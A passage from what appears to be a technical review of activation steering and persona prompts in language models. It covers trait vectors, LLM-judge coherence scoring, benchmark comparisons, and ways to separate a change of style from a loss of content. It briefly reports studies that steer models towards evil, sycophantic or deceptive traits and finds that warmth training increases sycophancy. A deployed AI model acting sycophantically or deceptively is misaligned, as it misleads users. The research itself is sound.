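In symbols, Izawa and colleagues' difference of averages is

$$v = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} h(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

$T$ and $N$ are the sets of replies written under trait prompts and neutral prompts, and $h(x)$ is the average of the activations over all tokens in reply $x$. Suppose a layer had only two activations instead of thousands, and these averaged (3, 1) for humorous replies and (1, 1) for neutral ones. The vector would be (2, 0), with a 0 because the second activation has the same average in both sets. The vector also includes any other differences between the sets, so if the humorous replies contain more exclamation marks, adding the vector may produce more of those too.

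A strength of 1 moves the neutral average onto the trait average at that layer, and higher strengths move it beyond anything the prompts produced. The same strength can still produce shifts of different sizes in different studies, because the vector's length depends on the trait, the model and the layer.

### The coherence prompt

Many steering studies score coherence with the same prompt, which Heyman and Vandeputte reprint and credit to *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). The judge receives one question and one answer and returns a score from 0 to 100. A score of 0 means the answer makes no sense and isn't even valid English, 50 means it makes some sense but rambles, and 100 means the model clearly understood the question and the answer contains "no hallucinations or other signs of confusion".

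Under the prompt, the judge must score coherence independently of other traits and ignore whether the answer is correct or logical. A completely wrong answer can score 100 if it is coherent, "e.g., something a mean person might say". This is a sensible way to keep a cruel or defeatist answer from losing points for its attitude. But it is hard to reconcile with the rule that an answer scoring 100 contains no hallucinations, and a judge could follow either instruction.

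A high score therefore doesn't show that a reply is consistent with the persona or the earlier conversation, because the judge sees neither. The baker's suggestion of a swim and the advice to take the car the other speaker has sold could both score 100. The remark about loaves should lose points for ignoring the question, but the scale doesn't specify how many. If the judge takes the instruction to disregard logic literally, even the nonsensical claim that the beach is there only on Sundays might score well.

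Some of Izawa and colleagues' sample replies illustrate the scores. Qwen2.5-7B had a trait prompt throughout, so at strength 0 only the prompt was applied. In the humorous replies, the model explains how to recycle household items, and in the defeatist ones it suggests what to tell colleagues after missing a deadline.

| Steering strength | Humorous reply: trait, coherence | Defeatist reply: trait, coherence |
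|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9, 78.3 | 53.8, 89.5 |
| 1 | 91.2, 45.6 | 89.1, 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 86.9, 10.7 | 90.1, 58.8 |
| 2 | 68.8, 2.2 | 94.9, 52.8 |
| 2.5 | 55.9, 0.3 | 95.8, 37.1 |

The first humorous reply gives usable advice between the jokes, such as rinsing bottles and taking batteries to a collection point. By strength 2, the text is mostly the word "like". The trait score falls as well, since a text has to make some sense to be funny. The defeatist reply at strength 2 still answers the question, suggesting that the user admit the project wasn't going to work out, but it is full of "uh" and "you know". These filler words may account for some of its lost points.

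### Fifty behaviours at rising strength

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested a much wider range of behaviours, steering Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 of them at strengths from 1 to 20. The behaviours included personality traits, misaligned behaviour such as deception, character types such as pirates, public figures such as Marie Curie, and formatting habits. GPT-4.1 scored the trait, coherence and relevance in separate calls. Coherence covered logical consistency and fluency. Relevance meant staying on the topic of the question, with deductions for digressions and hallucinations.

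Trait scores peaked at a low or moderate steering strength and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and came close to zero at the highest strengths, so replies that showed the most of a trait had already lost some relevance. A few behaviours, mostly to do with formatting and style, did benefit from stronger steering. In a separate test with a vegan persona, calculating the vector from more examples raised the strength at which replies broke down.

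Across all trials, steered replies averaged 44.0 for relevance, while replies from two prompted models averaged 78.6 and 82.4. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompts. Bas and Novak observe that steered models often abandon the question and display the steered behaviour instead, which resembles an extreme form of persona overuse.

These averages probably exaggerate how much steering lowers the quality of replies in practice. "All trials" seems to include the highest strengths, which no developer would choose after seeing the replies, so a study that stopped at strength 5 would have reported a smaller loss. Also, one of the two prompted models was a version of GPT-4, which is far more capable than Llama 3.1 8B. The shape of the curves is better evidence than the averages because it doesn't depend on how high the researchers set the strength.

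Bas and Novak also compared trait scores for steering and prompting on the same model.

| Behaviour | Steered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition the model already has but can't supply knowledge, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. If so, steering would suit the baker's gloomy humour but not the two dogs. But the paper is not entirely consistent. In its description of the curves, character types and formatting habits have the highest peaks, and personality traits have lower ones. Public figures come last in both accounts, so that result is more reliable than the rest of the ranking. The experiment used a single model and steered only one of its layers, and they acknowledge that other layers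 might suit some behaviours better.

### Standard tests that miss the collapse

Developers often check a modified model with existing tests. Izawa and colleagues found that three such tests gave little warning of incoherent replies. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six traits: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and defeatist. Coherence collapsed in both directions, but sooner and more steeply when steering strengthened the trait than when it pushed replies back towards neutral.

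The first test was MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. For every trait except hallucination, scores fell by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the model's ordinary replies had broken down. This is probably because a multiple-choice answer takes only about one token. In a long reply, the model builds on its own steered words, so errors can accumulate.

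The second test, IFEval, checks whether replies follow instructions that a program can verify, such as avoiding commas. Scores fell modestly, but coherence had already collapsed at lower trait strengths.

The third measure was perplexity, which indicates how surprising a text is to a language model:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i)\right)$$

Here $P(w_i)$ is the probability that the unsteered model gives to token $i$ after reading the tokens before it, and $n$ is the number of tokens. If every token had a probability of one in ten, perplexity would be 10. In Qwen, perplexity rose about equally in both directions, although coherence fell much faster in one of them. In Llama, perplexity followed coherence more closely. Repetition can make perplexity misleading. After twenty repetitions of "like", the model gives another "like" a high probability, so the text can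 have low perplexity and still be nonsense.

Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, nevertheless used perplexity as their main check on quality. They excluded any setting that raised it by 50% or more, and in the remaining settings the trait score rose steadily with strength. Scores may have fallen in the excluded settings, so this result doesn't contradict Bas and Novak's finding that trait scores eventually fall. The replies in Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues' study were also at most 20 tokens long, which leaves little room for rambling.

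### How far people agreed with the coherence judge

If standard tests miss the collapse, detecting it depends heavily on the LLM judge. Izawa and colleagues asked three people which reply in a pair was more coherent, or which showed more of the trait, using 60 pairs for each question. The annotators agreed with GPT-4.1-mini's scores 91.7% of the time on coherence and 92.8% on the trait.

The pairs were easy to judge, though, because GPT-4.1-mini had scored one reply above 80 and the other between 10 and 30. The test therefore doesn't show whether people would notice the difference between a 78 and an 85. The annotators may also have relied on the replies' appearance. The researchers noticed that incoherent replies were often in capital letters with no line breaks, especially for the passionate, humorous and sycophantic traits. Agreement on coherence was 100% for those three traits and 80%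 to 90% for the others.

### Comparing methods at equal coherence

A strength of 2 can have a mild effect in one method and ruin the replies in another, so comparing two methods at the same strength is meaningless. Researchers instead plot each method's trait score against its coherence at many strengths, which gives a trade-off curve. They then need a way to reduce each curve to a single number.

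Some experiments report the trait score at a fixed coherence, often 80. Heyman and Vandeputte search for the strength that gives this coherence by repeatedly halving the range of strengths, then estimate the trait score from the nearest results on either side. For example, if one strength gives a coherence of 84 and a trait score of 60, and a slightly higher one gives 76 and 72, the estimated trait score at a coherence of 80 is 66.

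Izawa and colleagues average the trait score over a range of acceptable coherence:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{c_{\max} - 80}\int_{80}^{c_{\max}} t(c)\,dc$$

Here $t(c)$ is the highest trait score that the method reaches with a coherence of at least $c$. Suppose $c_{\max}$ is 90. Method A reaches a trait score of 70 at coherences up to 85 but only 40 above that, while method B reaches 50 throughout. A scores higher on average (55 to 50) and at a coherence of 80 (70 to 50), but B scores higher at a coherence of 90 (50 to 40). The choice of coherence level can therefore change which method looks better.

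The upper limit, $c_{\max}$, is the best coherence that the least coherent method achieves. This gives all methods the same range, but adding a poor method to the comparison can change every method's score. The lower limit of 80 is also a matter of judgment. The recycling advice with jokes was readable but scored 78.3 before any steering, so it would fall just outside the acceptable range.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of controlling language models, uses a different approach. A judge gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 for showing the intended concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the benchmark combines the three with a harmonic mean, as the Persona Appropriateness Score does with its two averages:

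$$H = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b} + \frac{1}{c}}$$

If any score is 0, the harmonic mean is 0.

| Concept, instruction, fluency | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 1.33 | 0 |

An ordinary average would rank a fluent reply that shows the concept perfectly but ignores the instruction above a mediocre reply that is somewhat fluent, shows some of the concept and partly follows the instruction. *AxBench* also chooses each method's strength on half of the instructions and tests it on the other half, because a method could otherwise benefit from a strength that happened to suit the test questions.

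### Steering only three attention heads

The usual steering method adds a vector to the running total of the outputs of the model's earlier components. Izawa and colleagues suspected that this also amplifies information unrelated to the trait. They looked for a more precise place to intervene and found it in the attention heads, the dozens of components in each layer that gather information from earlier tokens.

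To find the layer, the researchers calculated trait vectors throughout the model and looked for where their direction suddenly changed. This was layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama. They then measured how much each head in that layer contributed to the trait vector. Three heads stood out in each model, and they used the same three for all six traits in Llama and five of the six in Qwen. For the sixth, hallucination, they used three heads in layer 19.

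They compared steering at several places in the model, using the average trait score at a coherence of 80 or more. The table shows one case where steering the three heads scored highest and one where it didn't. In both cases the prompt was neutral, so the trait had to come from the steering.

| Where the vector is added | Humorous, Qwen | Hallucinating, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Running total at the end of the layer | 17.8 | 26.4 |
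| Running total after the attention step | 29.6 | 56.3 |
| Combined output of all the layer's heads | 28.9 | 36.3 |
| Three heads | 60.7 | 38.5 |

Each model had twelve cases, six in which steering strengthened a trait and six in which it suppressed one that the prompt called for. Steering three attention heads scored highest in eleven cases for Qwen and nine for Llama. In Llama's other three cases, which strengthened the evil, sycophantic and hallucinating traits, adding the vector after the attention step scored highest and steering the three heads came second. Izawa and colleagues suggest that harmful replies involve more than style and draw partly on the same components as factual reasoning.

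Because $t(c)$ takes the best result available at each coherence, a lucky run can raise it. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation with a pessimistic version of the curve. The three heads still led for humour in Qwen, scoring 40.8 against at most 13.3 for the other three places in the table.

### Steering compared with prompting

When *AxBench* appeared, prompting beat every steering method it tested. On *AxBench*'s leaderboard, prompting averages 0.894 out of 2, and steering with a difference of averages manages only 0.239. Heyman and Vandeputte set out to close this gap by imitating what a prompt does inside the model. They had noticed that prompts intervene most strongly at the ends of sentences and at points where the reply could turn towards or away from the trait. Their method therefore lets the strength vary from token to token:

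$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,v, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)$$

The factor $\lambda(h)$ depends on each token's activations $h$, so some tokens can receive a large push and others none. The researchers trained $v$, $w$ and $b$ to reproduce the activations that a trait prompt causes. They applied the method at one layer or at every layer, and compared it with versions that push every token equally.

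The table gives trait scores averaged over the evil, sycophantic and hallucinating traits. The first number in each cell is the score at a coherence of 80, and the second is the score at the same coherence as prompted replies.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, one layer | 46.1, 28.9 | 49.8, 30.2 | 74.8, 34.8 |
| Trained, one layer, equal push | 79.3, 57.4 | 89.0, 50.1 | 71.6, 48.8 |
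| Trained, one layer, varying push | 91.1, 66.8 | 98.8, 74.7 | 83.3, 60.9 |
| Trained, every layer, equal push | 98.9, 95.8 | 98.9, 91.3 | 96.1, 83.6 |
| Trained, every layer, varying push | 98.6, 92.5 | 99.2, 96.4 | 96.8, 83.9 |
| Prompt | –, 91.5 | –, 95.7 | –, 71.6 |

When steered replies are as coherent as prompted ones, the usual method falls far short of prompting. The last steering method slightly beats prompting on both Llama models and clearly beats it on Qwen. Varying the push helps a lot when steering at one layer. When steering at every layer, it makes little difference, and on Llama 3.2 3B the equal push did better. The coherence level matters because at 80, all the methods that steer every layer score above 96, and most of the differences between them appear only at the stricter level.

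The coherence scores warrant caution. GPT-4.1-mini assigned them and had also filtered incoherent replies out of the training examples, so the trained methods may suit this particular judge. The coherence prompt also gives conflicting instructions for hallucination, one of the three traits.

Heyman and Vandeputte also tested their method on 500 *AxBench* concepts for each of two Gemma models. The table compares prompting with the version of their method that steers every layer with varying strength.

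| Score, from 0 to 2 | Gemma 2 2B: prompt, steering | Gemma 2 9B: prompt, steering |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the concept | 0.719, 1.064 | 1.055, 1.202 |
| Relevant to the question | 1.760, 1.427 | 1.858, 1.743 |
| Fluent | 1.072, 1.042 | 1.132, 1.096 |
| Combined | 0.720, 0.871 | 1.054, 1.120 |

Steering had a higher combined score than prompting for both models, but its replies were less relevant, noticeably so for the smaller model. Because the combined score is a harmonic mean, a reply that fails completely on one quality can't score well, but a method can still score higher overall if it gains more on the concept than it loses on relevance. A developer who cares most about answering the user would choose the prompt here, despite its lower combined score.

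The combined scores are also lower than the harmonic means of the three averages. For example, the harmonic mean of 0.719, 1.760 and 1.072 is about 1.04, but the combined score is 0.720. The benchmark calculates a harmonic mean for each reply and then averages the results, so every reply with a 0 on any quality lowers the combined score.

### When the model only sounds different

All these comparisons rely on a judge's impression of the trait. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, checked such impressions against the model's choices. They steered Qwen2.5-7B towards altruism and had it play simple economic games. In one, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give another player. It gave an average of $15 without steering and $55 at a steering strength of 3, so steering changed its choices as well as its language.

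The ratings and the model's choices did not always change together. In a game about making amends for a loss the model had caused, the altruism rating tripled between strengths 0 and 5, while the amount offered rose by only 50%. With a forgiveness vector, ratings and choices sometimes moved in opposite directions. When another player had betrayed its trust, a strongly steered model wrote warmly about rebuilding confidence and earned a high rating, but sent less money than before. At extreme strengths, the reasons it gave sometimes didn't match its final choice.

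A persona often implies decisions as well as wording, such as whether a cautious character recommends a risky investment. A high trait score doesn't guarantee that those decisions fit the character, although for a chatbot that only talks, the wording may be most of what matters.

### What causes the damage

Because only the strength changes, a consistent fall in coherence or relevance must be an effect of the steering. This is an advantage over comparing two chatbots that differ in many ways. The trait itself may not be the cause, however, because steering strongly enough in any direction could disrupt a model. Steering with a random vector of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

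The comparisons at equal coherence suggest that much of the loss of coherence comes from the method used to produce the trait. With Qwen, steering three heads produced far more humour than the usual method at the same level of coherence. On Llama 3.2 3B, a prompt reached a trait score of 91.5, compared with 28.9 for the usual steering method. If sounding humorous or sycophantic necessarily made replies incoherent, the method would not matter so much.

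### Prompted personas and larger models

We therefore can't assume that the losses Bas and Novak measured carry over to a chatbot that gets its persona from a prompt. Prompting and steering do have overlapping mechanisms. Sun and Zhang found that prompts for altruism move a model's activations along the same vector they used for steering. When Izawa and colleagues switched off the strongest heads in a model with a trait prompt, the trait score fell sharply. But a prompt doesn't affect every token equally, and a developer can't set its strength to a number such as 20.

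A test of prompting would have to compare the same model with and without the instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte's results on IFEval include such a comparison, though for format instructions rather than traits. Coherence was lower with the instruction in all four models, by 7.8 points for Phi-3 Mini, 9.0 for Mistral 7B, 5.7 for Gemma 2 2B and 1.8 for Gemma 2 9B. Some of this drop may only reflect the judge giving lower scores to odd formats, such as text entirely in capitals. Still, a prompt can evidently lower the score too, though by much less than strong steering does.

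Most of these experiments used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Some larger models seem to withstand steering better. Izawa and colleagues found no drop in the coherence of Gemma 3 12B, even at the highest trait score. With Qwen3 30B, the damage depended on which layer they steered.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B. The researchers prompted each model to be dishonest or dismissive and used steering to restore honesty or compassion. At the best layers, Llama's coherence scores were about 87 to 95. At later layers, strong steering with an equal push still severely damaged coherence when the aim was compassion.

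This result offers limited reassurance about personas. The researchers accepted only settings that kept at least 90% of a well-behaved model's coherence, so the chosen settings were bound to score well. The researchers were also steering the model back towards its usual helpful manner, and Izawa and colleagues had found that strengthening an unusual trait does more harm than returning to neutral. In conversations of several turns, steering every token equally made the model repeat itself a great deal. Two methods that changed only the tokens whose activations looked dishonest or dismissive caused much less repetition.

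Herbster and colleagues' coherence score covers fluency, structure and grammar, so a well-written reply that ignores the question could still get full marks. Bas and Novak's separate relevance score would be a useful addition to tests of larger models, because even the best steering method fell behind prompting on relevance in *AxBench*.

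## Separating a change of style from a loss of content

When a judge scores a steered reply for relevance or coherence, or compares two replies side by side, the result can reflect the judge's taste as well as the quality of the content. "Beach. Then lunch. It's not complicated" answers the newcomer's question about a free Saturday in a seaside town, but a judge may mark it down for being rude. "Ah, Saturday by the sea, where even the gulls have given up" is vivid and in character but suggests nothing to do, and a judge who enjoys it may overlook that.

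### Traits that can leave the content alone

A funny reply can include all the advice that a neutral one would, so for a trait like humour it makes sense to ask how a judge would score the same content in both styles.

Evasiveness and a tendency to invent facts are partly failures of content, so no test can fully separate style from content for these traits. A reply that gives a full and direct answer, for example, isn't evasive. A judge can still look for faults that the trait doesn't call for. An evasive character should dodge the question about Saturday, but has no reason to contradict itself or to recommend a drive in the car that the other speaker has sold. If developers write down beforehand which failures the trait requires, they can count the others.

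Many traits can affect style alone or also change the content. A gloomy character can still recommend the beach, but a defeatist one may advise staying in. A warm character may add kind words to a correction, or leave the correction out to be kind. Irony is also awkward, because the literal words mean the opposite of what the speaker intends, and the reader understands the content only by recognizing the irony.

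### A two-by-two test

When a trait can change a reply's style without changing its content, a developer can measure how style affects the judge's scores by writing four versions of each reply, pairing sound or damaged content with a neutral or in-character style. The replies and scores in the example below are invented, and each score represents an average over many questions.

| | Neutral style | Gloomy style |
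|---|---|---|
| Sound content | "Walk along the beach in the morning, then have lunch in town." **85** | "Walk along the beach in the morning, if the rain lets you, then have lunch in town. It passes the time." **70** |
| Damaged content | "Saturdays in seaside towns can be quiet or busy." **40** | "Saturdays in seaside towns are quiet or busy. Either way, they end." **35** |

Suppose that a chatbot steered towards gloom averages 62 on the same questions. It has lost 23 points compared with the neutral 85, and the top row shows that gloom alone costs 15:

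$$85 - 62 = (85 - 70) + (70 - 62) = 15 + 8$$

The remaining 8 points are the estimated loss of content. They are the difference between the scores of gloomy replies with sound content and the steered replies, so the neutral score cancels out. Fully damaged content lowers the score of gloomy replies by 35 points, so the steered replies are a little under a quarter of the way from sound to damaged.

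This calculation assumes that the effects of style and content add up. In the example they don't quite, because gloom costs 15 points when the content is sound but only 5 when it is damaged. The difference is called an interaction:

$$(35 - 40) - (70 - 85) = 10$$

If style and damage interact, the split between style change and content loss depends on which effect the developer subtracts first. Damage that removes 8 of 35 points in the gloomy style would remove about 10 of 45 in the neutral style, leaving 13 points attributable to the gloomy style instead of 15. The difference between a content loss of 8 points and one of 10 hardly matters here, but a larger interaction could make the split arbitrary.

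The test also assumes that the gloomy rewrites are as gloomy as the steered replies, which a comparison of trait scores can check, and that the rewriting left the content unchanged, for which people should read a sample. It also needs enough questions. If the difference between two versions of a reply has a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, 100 questions give a standard error of 2, so a loss of 8 points is clear. With 20 questions, the standard error is about 4.5, and the same loss could be due to chance.

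The same test can reveal a judge who lets an appealing style make up for damaged content. Suppose a whimsical style raises the score of sound content from 85 to 88 and that of damaged content from 40 to 60. A steered chatbot that averages 80 seems to have lost only 5 of the 45 points that separate sound from damaged content without the style. But on the whimsical scale, which runs from 88 to 60, it has lost 8 of 28 points, more than a quarter, so the style hides most of the damage.

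Some of the material for such a test already exists. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write an empathetic and a non-empathetic answer to the same question, with similar facts and length. When the question had a right answer, GPT-4o based both versions on it. The researchers used the pairs to test automatic measures of empathy. Having a judge score the pairs for relevance instead would show how much its relevance scores depend on warmth alone.

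### Rewriting a fixed message in character

A more direct method is to fix the content and ask the model to change only the style. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (Zhu, 2026) gave models a neutral Chinese sentence and asked them to rewrite it in the style of a character, such as Sheldon from *The Big Bang Theory* or the Monkey King, Sun Wukong. The test had 150 sentences. Embedding similarity between the neutral sentence and the rewrite measured how much meaning survived, and a classifier trained on the characters' lines measured style.

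The table compares a small model trained with Zhu's method, the same model after ordinary fine-tuning, and GLM-4.7, a much larger model that received only a prompt. The last three columns use scales from 1 to 5, and the LLM judge was DeepSeek V3.2.

| Method | Similarity in meaning | Style | Meaning kept, according to people | Meaning kept, according to the LLM judge | Persona, according to the LLM judge |
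|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu's method | 0.878 | 0.730 | 4.41 | 4.81 | 3.14 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.883 | 0.580 | 4.47 | 4.20 | 3.80 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.614 | 0.958 | 3.24 | 4.46 | 4.92 |

GLM-4.7 had by far the strongest style and lost the most meaning. In one case, the neutral sentence was about having no special plans for the weekend and continuing to train. In the style of Zhongli, a dignified character from the game *Genshin Impact*, GLM-4.7 wrote about studying alchemy to strengthen his contract with the land of Liyue. The words are typical of Zhongli, but the new sentence doesn't mention the weekend.

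DeepSeek gave this model an almost perfect persona score, which Zhu attributes to the judge's bias towards obvious markers of character. The scores for meaning are more worrying, because DeepSeek ranked GLM-4.7 above the ordinary fine-tuned model, while people thought it kept much less of the meaning and the similarity measure also gave it a lower score. DeepSeek was asked specifically about meaning, so asking about one quality at a time did not stop a vivid style from affecting its judgement. Vividness also influenced people, who rated GLM-4.7's sentences the most natural of the three, at 3.02, although they noticed the missing content when asked about it.

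Combining style and meaning in one number can hide a loss of content. The harmonic mean ranks GLM-4.7 second at 0.740, close to Zhu's method at 0.759. Zhu therefore prefers a "valid style" score, which counts a rewrite's style only if its similarity in meaning exceeds 0.75. GLM-4.7 then falls to 0.194, which implies that only about a fifth of its rewrites passed. Its score depends heavily on the cut-off, though. At 0.60, GLM-4.7 scores 0.554, nearly level with the ordinary fine-tuned model's 0.575. Zhu's method ranks first at all four cut-offs tested.

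A rewrite can also fail by changing almost nothing. An exact copy of the neutral sentence would get a perfect score for similarity in meaning, and the fine-tuned model's version of the Zhongli sentence was nearly a copy. The score is therefore useful only alongside a measure of style.

Even a perfect result would show only that a model can put given content into a character's voice. A chatbot also has to decide what to say, and the trait may affect that decision.

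### Removing the style before judging

The reverse procedure starts from the chatbot's own reply. A second model rewrites it in plain language, and the judge scores the plain version. The neutral chatbot's replies should go through the same rewriting, so that any traces the rewriting leaves affect both sets of replies.

The rewriter may repair the content. Given the line about the gulls, a helpful model may produce "You could go to the beach and watch the gulls", which answers a question that the original didn't. Hiding the question from the rewriter makes this less likely, because it then has no question to answer. A developer can also test for repairs by sending replies with known damage through the rewriter. If the replies' average score rises from 40 to 55, the method will underestimate the damage in steered replies too.

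A rewriter can also remove content along with the style. If the only suggestion in a reply is inside a joke, deleting the joke deletes the suggestion. Neutral equivalents are also hard to find. For example, one character in Zhu's test sentences talks of pursuing eternity, which the neutral version turned into pursuing lasting values, a plainer goal but not quite the same one. Zhu also reports that traces of internet slang probably remained in the neutral training sentences after cleaning and rewriting.

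### Listing the points a reply must make

Instead of changing the reply, a developer can write a list of requirements before seeing any replies, and have the judge check each one. For the seaside question, the list might be:

- It suggests at least one thing to do.
- The suggestion is possible on a Saturday in a seaside town.
- It doesn't depend on having a car.

The rude reply about the beach and lunch meets all three requirements, and the line about the gulls fails the first. The judge has to point to the words that meet each requirement, so the judgment depends less on personal taste.

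The list must describe what any good reply does, rather than the details of one example. If the developer copies the points from a neutral reply, "mentions lunch" may become a requirement, and a reply in which the character recommends the ferry instead will fail it. Lists work better for questions with definite needs, such as how to treat a burn, than for small talk. They also miss problems the developer didn't foresee. A reply can meet every requirement and still make a false claim about the tides, so the developer also needs a separate check for contradictions and false statements.

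### Adjusting for length and formatting

Statistical adjustment leaves the replies as they are and estimates how much their visible features influenced the judge. For side-by-side comparisons, the usual tool is a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\Delta_{\text{length}} + \beta_2\,\Delta_{\text{format}}$$

$P$ is the probability that the judge prefers the persona chatbot's reply, and the two $\Delta$ terms are the differences in length and in formatting, such as the number of headings or lists. $\beta_0$ represents the preference that would remain if the replies had the same length and formatting. If $\beta_0$ is 0.2, the adjusted win rate is about 55%, whatever the raw win rate was. Two rankings of general chatbots introduced such adjustments in 2024. AlpacaEval, which uses an LLM judge, adjusts for length, and Chatbot Arena, which collects user votes, adjusts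 for length and formatting.

Error rates can also be adjusted for length. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to write more warmly and found that they gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often. The warm models' replies were also shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877. Every additional 100 characters was associated with 0.32 points fewer errors, so the 143-character difference would account for slightly under half a point. The regression gives a similar result, with a warmth effect of 6.99 points after adjustment.

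Such an adjustment can remove too much. If a terse character's replies are short because they leave out a necessary warning, adjusting for length hides the omission. It can also remove too little, because length and headings are easy to count but a gloomy or whimsical tone isn't. Adding a variable for the trait itself won't help if every persona reply has the trait and no neutral reply does, because the regression then can't separate the effect of the judge's dislike of gloom from the harm done by steering. The two-by-two test avoids this problem by including gloomy replies with sound content.

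### Questions with checkable answers

Some questions, such as what a country's capital is, have answers that don't depend on taste. A reply can include a joke and still name the right city. If accuracy on such questions falls when a chatbot takes on a trait, its replies have lost content, provided the scoring is accurate.

Style can still interfere with scoring. A program that accepts only "Paris" may reject "Ah, the city of light, Paris!" Asking for answers in a fixed format reduces the problem but may suppress the trait. Ibrahim and colleagues let the models answer freely and had GPT-4o mark the answers, then collected human annotations on 470 outputs as a check.

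The instructions that come with a persona can also change how a model approaches a task. When Shi and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to be warm, its score on school-level mathematics problems rose from 39% to 65%. Warmth itself seems unlikely to explain the gain. The baseline prompt had told the model to prioritise direct answers, and they suggest that the longer, more detailed warm prompt helped it reason. The same warm prompt lowered its score on medical reasoning from 43% to 22%. A better comparison would use a neutral prompt of the same length and detail.

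A model's accuracy on isolated questions is also a poor guide to how well it converses. Izawa and colleagues' steered models kept nearly all their accuracy on multiple-choice questions after their ordinary replies had broken down. Stable accuracy is therefore not good evidence that the content has survived, although a fall in accuracy is good evidence that some has been lost.

### Positive and negative personas

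Cheerful and gloomy characters might differ in what they talk about as well as in tone. *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation* tested this with persona facts from the ConvAI2 competition. A classifier picked out 2,691 clearly positive facts and 1,006 clearly negative ones, such as "I am bloated", and the researchers combined them into profiles. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters generated roughly 58,000 conversations, each model playing both characters at once.

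The table compares pairs whose characters have the original mixed profiles, only negative facts, or only positive facts. The contradiction figure is the share of contradictions among cases where a message restated or contradicted a persona fact.

| Model | Contradictions: original, negative, positive | Coherence from GPT-4o, 1 to 5: original, negative, positive |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3%, 14.7%, 9.8% | 4.39, 4.57, 4.65 |
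| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3%, 13.5%, 8.8% | 4.34, 4.27, 4.38 |
| Ministral 8B | 10.6%, 9.9%, 5.8% | 4.11, 3.95, 4.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.1%, 13.6%, 7.6% | 3.91, 3.77, 4.07 |

All four models contradicted negative profiles more often than positive ones, and the researchers conclude that models overemphasise negative persona facts at the expense of coherence. But the negative profiles don't look especially harmful compared with the original ones, since they had fewer contradictions in three of the four models. The positive profiles stand out more. Human ratings of Qwen's conversations support this reading, though they cover only 40 conversations of each kind. On a scale from 1 to 3, coherence averaged 2.01 for the original profiles, 2.12 for the negative and 2.30 for the positive.

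A difference in contradictions is harder to attribute to the judge's taste than a low coherence score, because it comes from a contradiction detector. It could still reflect how the facts are worded. Negative facts often contain "not" or "don't", and the detector may be more likely to flag a contradiction when the text contains a negation.

The coherence scores are difficult to interpret because of the instructions to GPT-4o. The preprint of the same study prints the scale:

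| Score | Description of the conversation, in brief |
|---|---|
| 1 | All messages are unrelated to each other, or many contradict what came before |
| 2 | Some messages contradict what came before |
| 3 | Some messages are unrelated to what came before |
| 4 | Fairly fluent, but the topic doesn't flow smoothly |
| 5 | Perfectly fluent and well organised |

The scale treats a contradiction as simply a worse case of a change of topic. An average of 4 could mean that half the conversations are perfect and half contain a digression, or that two thirds are perfect and one third contain a contradiction. Gemma's drop from 4.07 with positive profiles to 3.77 with negative ones could therefore reflect more contradictions, more digressions or rougher transitions. The contradiction figures make more contradictions the likely explanation, but this can't be confirmed from the average score alone.

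How the models wrote the conversations mattered at least as much as the sentiment. When a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, wrote one message at a time and saw only the speaker's own profile, contradictions fell from 15.0% to 7.9%. Putting the more neutral facts first and adding an instruction to integrate negative and neutral ones lowered them to 6.1%. So a chatbot given negative facts won't necessarily contradict itself. In a separate experiment that gave each character a single fact, the most neutral facts tended to produce less coherent conversations than strongly positive or negative ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that strong sentiment causes the problems.

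### Training for warmth

The best-known evidence that changing a model's style can also change the content of its replies comes from Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models. The researchers took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each of ChatGPT's replies in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve its exact meaning and factual accuracy. They checked a random sample of 50, then fine-tuned Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. If the rewriting worked as intended, the new replies differed from the originals only in style.

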